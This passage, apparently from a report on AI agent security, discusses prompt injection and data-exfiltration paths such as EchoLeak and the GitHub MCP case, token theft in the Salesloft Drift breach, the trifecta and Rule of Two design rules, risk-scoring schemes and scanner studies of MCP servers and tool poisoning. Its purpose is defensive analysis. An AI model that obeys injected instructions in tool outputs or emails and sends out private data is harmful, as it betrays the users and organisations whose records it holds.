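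That solution works because the compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output. A language model has no such separation, so nothing marks whose request a tool call serves. According to The Record, a news site, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. That is right about the model, but the application around it can still use Hardy's idea. The shop could ask customers to log in and then let each chat session open only that customer's orders. Other people's addresses would then stay out of reach even if the model were still confused. The support mailbox is harder to protect this way because an email's sender address is weak proof of who wrote it.

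### Access tokens, broad permissions and shared accounts

The shop's assistant now uses a single service account for every visitor, which is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The application uses an access token to prove that it has the right to use the account. Most consent screens rely on a standard called OAuth, which typically issues a short-lived access token and a refresh token that the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

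A valid token identifies the application calling a database, but not whether the request began with the shop's staff, an honest customer or a line in a hostile email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, similarly says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams have to check whom the agent is acting for.

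The permissions attached to a token often exceed what the integration needs. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes integrations that needed very little access but held keys with broad privileges. For example, an integration meant only to read logs might also be allowed to edit or delete stored files. Mandiant's investigators commonly found keys with "wildcard" permissions, which cover every action of a certain kind. Mandiant gives no rate for these faults, and most of its clients already suspect an intrusion, so the finding shows that over-broad keys feature in real incidents but not how common they are elsewhere.

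Permissions also outlast their purpose. Microsoft (2026) observes that organisations often create applications for a single job and rarely remove them, and that the unused applications keep their access. Microsoft has an interest in the problem because it sells a product that finds such applications, but the mechanism is simple. A connector that someone tried for a week and forgot adds as much to the attack surface as one in daily use, and fewer people are likely to notice if something goes wrong with it.

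An attacker can exploit a token in two ways. The first is to trick the assistant into using it, which limits the attacker to what the assistant's tools allow. If the shop's search tool returns one customer at a time, the attacker must request each record separately. The second, which the r × s count leaves out, is to steal the token and contact the database directly. The attacker can then do whatever the token permits, which may include exporting the whole customer table in one request. Direct requests bypass approval steps, instructions to the model and limits built into the tools.

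According to Mandiant, stolen tokens also often remain valid after the user logs out, and a thief can use one without triggering a request for a second login factor. An attacker may not need to steal a token at all. Microsoft found that in campaigns that began in mid-2025, callers pretending to be IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious application on the genuine consent screen. In several cases, the application was disguised as a standard Salesforce tool for moving data.

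### Two rules for dangerous combinations

A buyer can count pairs to learn how many paths there are. Two rules of thumb from 2025 help the buyer judge whether a product has the combination of properties that makes any path worth attacking.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names the combination behind EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent may have any two of these properties but not all three. Vendors had promptly fixed nearly all the earlier attacks Willison lists, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

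A vendor can't do that for a combination of tools it never sees. The Model Context Protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so a customer may get private data from one, untrusted text from another and an outgoing channel from a third. A single connector can also provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes containing the private code.

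Willison is also sceptical of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that figure "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 20 different wordings has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeated attempts are rarely independent, but an attacker can make many of them with little effort.

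Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. It labels the properties A, B and C:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

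Meta's example is an email assistant that reads incoming messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it without access to sensitive data, or restrict C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. It could search the internet first and then open internal files, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that point.

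The shop's assistant has all three properties under either rule. Several changes would bring it into line.

| Version of the assistant | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | Forbidden | Forbidden without supervision | Nothing |
| Cannot search customer records | Allowed | Allowed | Answers about orders |
| Reads only what staff write | Allowed | Allowed | Direct contact with customers |
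| Writes drafts that only staff see, and has no tools that act | Allowed | Allowed | Instant replies and parcel checks |
| As built, but staff approve every reply and action | No exception | Allowed | Instant replies |

Removing the email and fetch tools would not be enough, because a stranger in the chat window could still get data out through the assistant's answers. Any public assistant that can see other people's records has this problem, which is why the drafts in the fourth row go to staff.

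The two rules differ on harm that doesn't involve stealing data. Suppose the shop gives a refund tool to the version that only writes drafts. The trifecta permits this because issuing a refund doesn't send private data to anyone, but Meta's rule doesn't because paying out money changes state. Meta's rule is therefore safer for an assistant that can delete files or spend money.

Meta is too optimistic, however, about agents that have only A and C. In its email example, Meta says that removing B leaves an injected instruction with "no meaningful impact". But even without access to customer records, the shop's assistant could still send a fake refund page from the shop's real address to anyone the attacker names. Treating the shop's mail account as a sensitive system would fix the argument, but the assistant would then have all three properties again. Whether an agent counts as having only A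 and C therefore depends on how broadly the developer reads "sensitive".

The two rules are largely consistent with the pair count. If a product takes no untrusted input, r is zero, and if it can take no outward action, s is zero, so in either case there are no pairs. Without private data, pairs can remain, but an attacker has less to steal through them. Once a product has all three properties, though, the rules give the same result for 4 pairs as for 144. They are most useful just before a customer turns on the connector that adds the missing property, because that one change greatly widens what an attacker can reach.

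Both posts argue from known attacks, and neither tests the rules in an experiment. Meta describes the reduction in severity as deterministic, which is true only if ordinary code keeps the missing property absent. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings as a limitation, and the shop's staff might do the same after approving dozens of requests in a morning.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies linked Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records and support cases, and Drift held the tokens for those links.

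Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and reported the findings on its *Trust Center*, a page of security notices. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into the GitHub account where Salesloft stores its code, downloaded the contents of several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

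*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens for a separate Drift email feature to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google widened its warning and told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

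Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, was one of the victims and published a detailed account. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days learning how the support records were organised and how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the attacker used a bulk export to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

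The attacker never needed to fool a model or even send Drift's chatbot a message. Larsen and colleagues say the campaign did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker used valid tokens to send requests through an interface that Salesforce provides for this purpose. A chatbot that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Applying the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two would not have helped either, because both concern what an agent can do and this attacker bypassed the agent.

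Published victim counts vary because they measure different things. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) in August that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The figure of 700 is closer to a count of exposed organisations and may include some that lost nothing. The figure of 22 is a minimum, because it omits companies that kept quiet or were still checking. Cloudflare reported "hundreds of organizations" reached through a single integration point. The true number of victims is probably well above 22, but there is no evidence in these sources that it reached 700.

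The theft is strong evidence about the risks of integrations but weak evidence about the risks of AI. Drift's chat feature gave companies a reason to hand over the tokens, but any other software vendor could have stored them just as badly. Microsoft describes two later campaigns of the same kind, one through applications from Gainsight in November 2025 and one through Klue, a market intelligence platform, in June 2026. In both, attackers used access that customers had already approved to query and copy their Salesforce records. Microsoft does not give the number of victims for either campaign.

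### When many products share a component

A company that reviews its own connectors carefully can still depend on how a vendor protects all its customers' tokens. Suppose 700 companies each build their own chat integration, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing its token, independently of the others. On average, seven companies lose a token each year, and the chance of fifty losing one in the same year is negligible. Now suppose they all use one vendor, which has the same 1% chance of losing every token it holds. The average is still seven a year, but all 700 companies lose their tokens together, on average once in 100 years, and none do in the other years.

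A score for a single product cannot capture how products fail together. The 1% may also change, because a specialist vendor might protect tokens better than 700 separate companies would, but a store of 700 tokens is a more attractive target than a single token. Mandiant reports that some groups have begun to concentrate on stealing integration credentials from software vendors, which suggests that attackers see these stores as attractive targets.

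Other shared parts also link products. If a model tends to obey a certain kind of planted instruction, every product built on it may inherit the weakness. Attackers have also tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used code library that applications use to call models. Such an attack can reach every application that installs the altered version. Dehghantanha adds that an attacker can take over an outside service that an agent trusts, such as an email account or a document database, and use it to send the agent hostile content.

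A breach at a vendor can also expose its customers' customers. When Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases, it found 104 of its own API tokens, a kind of credential that customers sometimes paste into support requests. Some of those customers may never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

Sharing a vendor can make repairs faster too, since Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's access for all their customers on one day. But Salesloft could cancel only the OAuth tokens centrally, so customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves. The repair also interrupted service for everyone. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, restored its core chat functions on 16 September and restored the remaining integrations gradually after that. Mandiant recommends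 a separate credential for each integration, with only the permissions it needs, so that a company can cancel one without disconnecting the rest.

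## How can the exposure of one AI product be scored?

A score for each option would help someone choose between two assistants or decide whether to switch on another connector. One possible score is the number of source-to-action pairs, but it gives a tool that sends an email the same weight as a tool that wipes a disk. Manadhata and colleagues weighted each part of a system by the damage it could do and the effort an attacker would need. A simplified version of their method works for the shop's assistant.

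### Adding up the tools

Each channel that reads outsiders' text scores 1 point, and each tool that sends something out scores 3. If people have to sign in to reach a channel or tool, its score is divided by 3. The shop's assistant reads the chat window and the support mailbox, and it can send emails and fetch web addresses. None of the four requires a sign-in, so the total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The shop then adds the ticket system, which both reads and writes and is open only to customers with an account. This adds (1 + 3)/3 = 1.33, bringing the total to 9.33.

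That is a rise of 17%, while the number of pairs rises from 4 to 9. The sum increases by 1.33 points for the ticket system regardless of what else the shop has connected, even though a hostile ticket can now trigger an email and a hostile email can trigger a reply in a ticket. Ten such ticket systems would raise the sum to 21.33, less than three times the original, and the number of pairs to 144, which is 36 times the original. The pair count is only an upper bound, but the sum ignores combinations entirely. An assistant with eight open reading channels and no way to send anything would also score 8, despite having no pairs.

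The sum also doesn't account for what an attacker could steal. The customer-record search adds no points because outsiders can't write to the records. Removing it would therefore leave the score at 8, even though it would take away most of what an attacker wants.

The percentage rise depends heavily on the sign-in divisor but not on the weight given to sending tools. If a sending tool counted for 10 points instead of 3, the scores would be 22 and 25.67, which is still a rise of 17%, because the ticket system has the same mix of reading and sending as the rest of the assistant. With a sign-in divisor of 1, the ticket system would raise the score by 50%, and with a divisor of 10, by only 5%. If anybody can open a customer account in a minute, 50% is closer to the truth.

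### Rating what an agent can do: AIVSS

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. To produce a CVSS score, an assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data the flaw exposes. A calculator then converts the answers into a number using a table that experts compiled.

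AIVSS version 0.5 adds ten factors that describe the agent: autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, self-modification, planning, awareness of context, and opacity. The assessor rates each one 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The sum, from 0 to 10, is the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS). The final score is an average:

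AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) / 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers are already using and 0.97 by default. Averaging lowers the score of a serious flaw if the agent around it is fairly simple.

Version 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to 19 March 2026, removes that effect. It keeps the three-point ratings, replaces planning with reliance on natural language, and sets out in writing what earns each rating. The AARS is no longer a plain sum:

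AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The new formula starts with the flaw's own severity score and adds part of the difference between that score and 10, based on the agent's abilities. The new mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP works through ten scenarios with weak defences. The table shows four of them, with the scores the older formula gives for the same ratings.

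| Scenario | CVSS | Sum of factors | Version 0.5 formula | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Agent loads a sabotaged code library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Employee poisons the documents an agent searches | 5.8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Attacker gradually steers an assistant into inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

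The new formula moves nearly all the scores towards the top of the scale. By CVSS alone, three of the ten scenarios are critical, three high, three medium and one low. Under version 0.8, seven are critical and three high. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within one band as equal, so the scores give a team little help in deciding which of the seven critical scenarios to fix first.

The scenario in the last row involves no outside tools, so its rating for tools is 0. It is still in the high band because six other factors, including opacity and unpredictability, each earn a full point. Being hard to audit therefore adds as much to an agent's score as controlling a company's cloud account. OWASP sensibly concludes from such cases that the owner should restrict the agent as well as patch the flaw. It also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the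 step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to adding up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The shop's assistant would get about 5 points on the ten factors. It gets 1 point each for acting on live customers without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. It gets half a point each for its limited tools, its use of context, its partial logs and its memory of the current conversation. The ticket system would not change any of these ratings, because the middle rating for tools already covers a mix of limited read and write access. The assistant gets 0 for changing identity because it always uses the same service account, even though that shared account is one of its main weaknesses.

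The multiplier for strong mitigation, 0.67, caps the score at 6.7, in the medium band, however severe the flaw. OWASP says this value is provisional and that it will adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. AIVSS version 0.8 also can't score a product without a known flaw, though the factor sum can still describe one.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different 0-to-10 exposure score for 6,309 agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. The score reflects how far a skill's capabilities reach and factors such as autonomy and memory. Almost half the skills (3,128) scored 0, and the median of the rest was 7.1, so very few skills scored near the overall mean of 3.44. A skill can score 0 and still have a capability that the researchers class as elevated, such as running shell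 commands or reading files, as at least 1,250 did. A high score doesn't mean that a skill's author is hostile, since about four in five skills in the top two exposure bands showed no sign of malicious intent.

### Multiplying probability, impact, privilege and persistence

AIVSS relies on an assessor's judgement of what an agent can do. Jamshidi and colleagues, who measured how often attacks on OpenClaw succeed, proposed a formula in June 2026 that includes test results. They list the routes into the system, such as network ports and the interface for installing skills, and add up a product for each one:

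A = Σ P × I × γ × λ

P is the probability that an attack on the route succeeds, estimated from repeated trials. I is the impact, the share of the system's resources and credentials that a successful attacker can reach. γ (gamma) is privilege amplification, the ratio of the system's privilege after the attack to its privilege before. λ (lambda) is persistence, how long the route stays open before somebody fixes it. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed the number of routes.

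Suppose one hostile email in five works against the shop's assistant, each success exposes 60% of its resources, and privilege and persistence are both 0.5. The email route then contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03. If the shop halves the time it takes to fix such problems, the contribution also halves. That is reasonable, and a score that only summed the assistant's tools would not change.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a single term close to zero can remove almost all of a route's score. An attacker who makes the assistant send out customer records gains no new privilege, because the assistant already has access to them. The ratio γ would be 1 before rescaling, and if the scale turns "no gain" into 0, the route adds nothing to the total. EchoLeak would then score 0, since it used only the access that Copilot already had. A user of the formula therefore needs a scale that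 keeps "no gain" well above 0.

Jamshidi and colleagues add two measures of the shape of the attack surface. One is entropy, which describes how evenly the total is spread over the routes. It is high when the danger is spread out and low when one route dominates, in which case fixing that route removes most of the danger. In their tests, entropy rose from 0.42 in normal use to 0.71 under prompt injection, and was 0.55 with defences. Entropy does not measure the size of the danger, so two equally dangerous routes give the same entropy whether both are trivial or both are disastrous.

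Curvature is the second derivative of the total, A, with respect to attacker strength, which is a weighted sum of abilities such as network reach, control over messages and access to the machine. If curvature is positive, each additional unit of strength increases A by more than the last. The published figure of 0.08 is the curvature of privilege escalation, not of A. The results give no value of A for any configuration, so the formula has yet to produce a published score. The evidence for the privilege curve is also thin, since the correlation between attacker strength and gains in privilege was only 0.235 across nine data points, which could easily be chance.

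The formula for combining several agents is mathematically flawed. When any one agent can trigger an action, the formula gives the combined attack surface as 1 minus the product of (1 − A) over the agents, where A is each agent's attack surface. This works for probabilities, which never exceed 1, but A can be larger than 1. Two agents with A = 3 would have a combined attack surface of 1 − (−2)(−2) = −3.

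Some of the trial results are also hard to reconcile. The compromise rate for seven agents fell from 86% to 48% when at least four of them had to agree on an action. These rates imply that an average of at least 4 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.38 = 2.3 agents were compromised per trial. At the single-agent rate of 24%, the average would be only 7 × 0.24 = 1.68. Either agents were easier to compromise in a group or the figures are not comparable. In both cases, a single-agent value of P would be a poor input for a system with several agents.

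### Counting steps and counting failures

Dehghantanha suggests measuring how far an attacker is from doing harm. The assessor draws the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another. Privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

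In the shop's assistant, an email influences the model and the model calls the email tool, so the PED is 2. If staff had to approve every outgoing email, that path would have 3 steps, but the PED would stay at 2 until they also had to approve web fetches, because only the shortest path counts. For the same reason, the ticket system leaves the PED unchanged. PED helps find the one path that somebody forgot to guard, but it reveals very little about how many paths there are.

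Every step normally counts as 1, so a weak filter adds as much distance as a careful human check. The result also depends on how the assessor draws the graph, since splitting the model into a planner and an executor adds a step without making the product safer. Even a long path may offer little protection, as EchoLeak got past three separate defences.

Unsafe action rate (UAR) comes from tests instead of a diagram. It is the share of test scenarios in which the agent does something that violates policy:

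UAR = scenarios with a violation / all scenarios

If the shop runs 100 attack scenarios and the assistant breaks a rule in 12, the UAR is 12%. Dehghantanha's definition also counts harmless scenarios, so adding 100 ordinary customer questions that the assistant handles without a violation would halve the UAR to 6%. A vendor that publishes a UAR should also publish the mix of scenarios. A related measure, policy adherence rate, is the share of actions that follow the rules. If the 100 attack scenarios involved 600 actions, 12 of them violations, adherence would be 98%, which sounds much better than the 12% UAR for the same events.

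To compute these rates, a tester replays each scenario several times, clears the agent's memory between runs and checks the logs for forbidden tool calls or network traffic. Dehghantanha advises never letting the agent grade itself and having people check 10–20% of the automatic labels. The tester must also decide whether to report the average across runs or count a scenario as failed if any run fails. The stricter rule gives a higher rate and better reflects a real attacker, who can keep trying. Dehghantanha defines these measures but reports no values for any product.

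### Writing down what the agent may do

Every score so far requires knowing which tools, accounts and approval steps a product has. Companies already keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program, to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An SBOM for the shop's assistant would list its code libraries, but it would not show that the assistant can email strangers without approval or that it uses one account to read all the customer records.

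*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a companion document that records how much the agent may do alone, what each tool can change, what the agent keeps in memory, which credentials it holds and their scope, when a person must approve an action, how it passes work to other agents, and what it logs. A program also calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy, the most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of the data, contact with outside systems, lasting memory, and weak oversight.

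Dutta and Moharir filled in the document for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether the document had the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. It had them for 100% of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for a similar inventory of AI models and their training. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose both the risks and the fields. It still shows that existing inventories leave out most of this information, but not that reviewers make better decisions with it.

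They then made 33 changes to the documents, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their comparison program identified all 33. This result too follows almost directly from the design, since each change altered a field that the program compares. The comparison could still be useful in practice. If the shop added the ticket system without installing a new library, its SBOM would stay the same, but comparing two AgentRiskBOM files would reveal a new tool with write access.

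The risk scores are less dependable. A second formula with different weights ranked the 13 agents in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73), but only six of them (46%) kept the same label, such as "moderate" or "high". In the main results, seven agents combine high autonomy with dangerous tools, which Dutta and Moharir call the high-risk quadrant, yet only AutoGPT, with 71 points, is labelled "high". They recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not as a certificate. The score also depends on honest and complete entries in the document, so forgetting to list a credential lowers the score even though the risk is unchanged.

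### Reach and success are different quantities

Researchers who attack agents in tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It resembles the unsafe action rate but leaves out harmless scenarios and doesn't count rule violations that fail to achieve the attacker's goal.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that compares an agent's tool calls with the user's request and with the way agents normally carry out similar tasks. On DTap, a set of tests that covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks devised by an AI system, hidden instructions succeeded in 38.7% of runs without the defence and 16.5% with it. On three older sets of tests, attacks on the defended agent succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. The difference between 16.5% and 1.4% comes partly from the attacks and perhaps partly from the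 model, since the researchers used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the others. They chose these models partly because attacks on them still worked often enough to measure, so 38.7% is not an estimate for AI products in general.

An exposure score describes what an attacker could reach, while an attack success rate describes how often an attempt works. A score that counts tools would have been the same for all seven models in the TicketOracle tests, although some resisted every direct attack and one resisted none. If the shop removes the customer-record search, a hostile email may be just as likely to make the assistant send a message, but the message will contain far less.

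A buyer needs one figure for how often attacks succeed and another for how much damage a successful attack can do. An assistant that resists 99% of attacks but can empty a bank account may be more dangerous than one that resists half of them and can only look up opening hours.

### Which scores have been checked against real compromises?

None of these scores has been compared, in the work that proposes it, with a record of which products attackers actually broke into.

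| Score | Inputs | Output | What its developers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS 0.8 | Severity of a flaw, ten ratings of the agent, exploit maturity, defences | 0 to 10 | Ten scenarios rated by expert judgement |
| OpenClaw metric | Probability, impact, privilege and persistence for each route | 0 to the number of routes | Parts of the formula, in simulated attacks |
| Privilege-escalation distance | A graph of the system | A number of steps | No measured values |
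| Unsafe action rate | Logs from test scenarios | 0 to 100% | No measured values |
| AgentRiskBOM | Declared tools, permissions, memory, approvals and logs | A record and a score out of 100 | Coverage of listed risks, detection of inserted changes, a second formula |

To test whether the scores predict compromises, someone would have to score a large group of products, follow them for a year or more, and count the compromises per customer. The scores would have some predictive value if products with high scores suffered more compromises, even after adjusting for how widely companies use them. Few products have enough confirmed compromises for this test, and vendors seldom publish the details of permissions and approval steps that an assessor would need. Until someone runs it, the scores are most useful for comparing two versions of one product, because the same assessor can apply the same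 weights to both and see what a new connector changes.

In the Salesloft Drift theft, attack tests on the chatbot would have missed the danger. A record of credential scope, like the one in AgentRiskBOM, could have shown customers that Drift's tokens allowed bulk exports from Salesforce, but it would not have shown that an attacker was already inside Salesloft's code repositories.

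## How many MCP servers are listed publicly, and how safe are they?

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. The registry is a public list from which users or programs find and install MCP servers, and anyone can publish a server on it. There are too many servers to inspect by hand, so researchers use automatic scanners, and the share of servers they report as unsafe depends heavily on how often the scanner is right.

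### From registry entries to source code

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the most complete check of the official registry. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded every entry, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Of these servers, 17,190 listed a seemingly usable address on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. But 2,548 of those addresses no longer worked and a few hundred more led to nothing the scanner could read, so Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 servers, or 66.3% of the registry. The percentages for flaws are shares of these 14,353 servers and may not hold for the other third, which includes services whose owners keep the code private.

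The scanner read up to 40 files from each repository and compared them with 31 patterns in eight classes. Each pattern describes how a certain mistake usually looks in code, such as a line that makes a server accept connections from every network address. Kraishan never ran the servers. At least one pattern matched in 2,183 servers (15.2%), and 1,599 (11.14%) had a match in one of the four classes that Kraishan rates as high severity: unauthenticated network exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning.

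### How precision changes the headline

A scanner match can be a false alarm, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. One person assigned all 414 labels. Of the 294 findings, 165 were real, so the scanner's overall precision, the share of its findings that are real, was 0.56. Precision varied widely between classes.

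| Class | What the scanner looks for | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | A server open to every network address or website, or with its login switched off | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Code that installs whatever version of a library is current | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch | A tool that fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
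| Command injection | Outside text that can run as a command | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | Wider permissions than the task needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Passwords or keys left in the code | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's credential sent on to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions in a tool's description | 0% | none to check | none |

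The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for network exposure, and 30 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, so the share corrected for false positives is 9.57% × 30/42, or about 6.8%. Adding the corrected shares for command injection and token passthrough gives about 7.6% for all high-severity problems, down from 11.14% before correction. The shares can be added because only about 2% of servers had findings in more than one class.

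A command-injection finding is weak evidence on its own. The scanner recognises a line that runs a command but can't trace where the command's text comes from, and the line is dangerous only if an outsider can influence that text. Of 152 flagged servers, about 25 probably have the flaw. An unpinned dependency is much easier to judge because the whole mistake is visible in one line. Kraishan suggests that developers let findings of that kind block a release automatically, and that they trace the data flow before asking a person to review a command-injection finding.

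Kraishan reads the corrected figures as lower bounds because multiplying by the scanner's precision removes false alarms but doesn't add flaws the scanner missed. A second reason is that the precision of 0.71 applies to single findings, while the headline figure applies to servers, and flagged servers had about two findings each. If a server has two findings and each is real with probability 0.71, the chance that at least one is real is higher than 0.71.

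The bound may be very loose for token passthrough, whose true share could be many times the corrected 0.54%. Kraishan found real problems in 2 of the 120 unflagged files, both of this class. Kraishan calls that 1.7% miss rate small, but it is a rate per file, and the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner would have missed problems in about 4,000 files, while the census found token passthrough in only 98 servers. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 5.9% of files.

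The corrected figures aren't strict minimums either. With 42 labels per class, the interval for network exposure runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. A stricter rater who accepted 25 of the 42 findings instead of 30 would have lowered the estimate to 5.7%. The figures also describe the code rather than the actual danger. A server that accepts connections from every address may sit behind a company firewall, and only a live scan, covered in a later section, can establish whether outsiders can reach it.

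Users who can't read code often judge a server by its popularity, usually its GitHub stars. Kraishan found almost no correlation between stars and scanner findings. When servers were ranked by stars, high-severity findings were least common in the top tenth (7.5%) and most common in the second tenth from the bottom (18.6%), with no clear order among the rest. Popular servers also tend to contain more code, which gives the scanner more to flag. After adjusting for size, age and upkeep, Kraishan estimates that the odds of a high-severity finding are about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. This helps few users choose a server, because the median server has one star.

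### Why other scanners give other answers

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran existing scanners on a much larger collection of servers. The scanners flagged 96.89% of them as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. The scanners also often disagreed. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, runs a scanner that covers 74,101 servers and puts 63% of them in its lowest risk band. Both figures may accurately reflect scanner output. They differ because one tool raises an alert whenever something could be wrong and another requires stronger signs.

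Scanners built on language models raise false alarms too. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro had an AI agent search more than 19,000 MCP repositories, and it reported 17,558 flaws. A second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of those at random, had another model filter them down to 438, and checked the 438 by hand. They confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the random sample.

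They then multiplied 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to estimate about 770 exploitable flaws, or 4% of repositories. But 4.1% is a share of reported flaws, not of repositories. Applied to the 15,000 reports, it gives about 610 flaws and fewer affected repositories, since some contain several flaws. They did not check whether the filter had thrown out real flaws, which would raise both estimates if it had.

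How a study defines a flaw matters at least as much as which scanner it uses. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing authentication as a flaw, because most MCP servers have no authentication. Missing authentication accounts for most of the high-severity total in the Kraishan census, and excluding it would lower the corrected rate from 7.6% to about 0.7%. The headline rates of 4% and 7.6% might therefore suggest more agreement between the studies than there is.

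Estimates of how common tool poisoning is differ the most in relative terms. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, based on a scanner made for MCP, and ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2%. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers a far larger collection and reports 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. Kraishan found no poisoning and puts the upper limit at 0.03% of servers.

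That limit is somewhat too low because the scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. The same calculation on those 4,238 gives about 0.09%. Blatant poisoning of the kind researchers have demonstrated still seems to be rare on the official registry. An attacker could evade the patterns by phrasing the instructions differently, and the 5.5% may include many false alarms, but no study has run both scanners on the same servers to check.

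### Change after installation

All these checks describe a server on one day. Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Between versions, 51.1% of these servers changed at least one of the three things the registry records for each version: a short description, the software packages to install, and the endpoint, which is the web address of a server that runs remotely.

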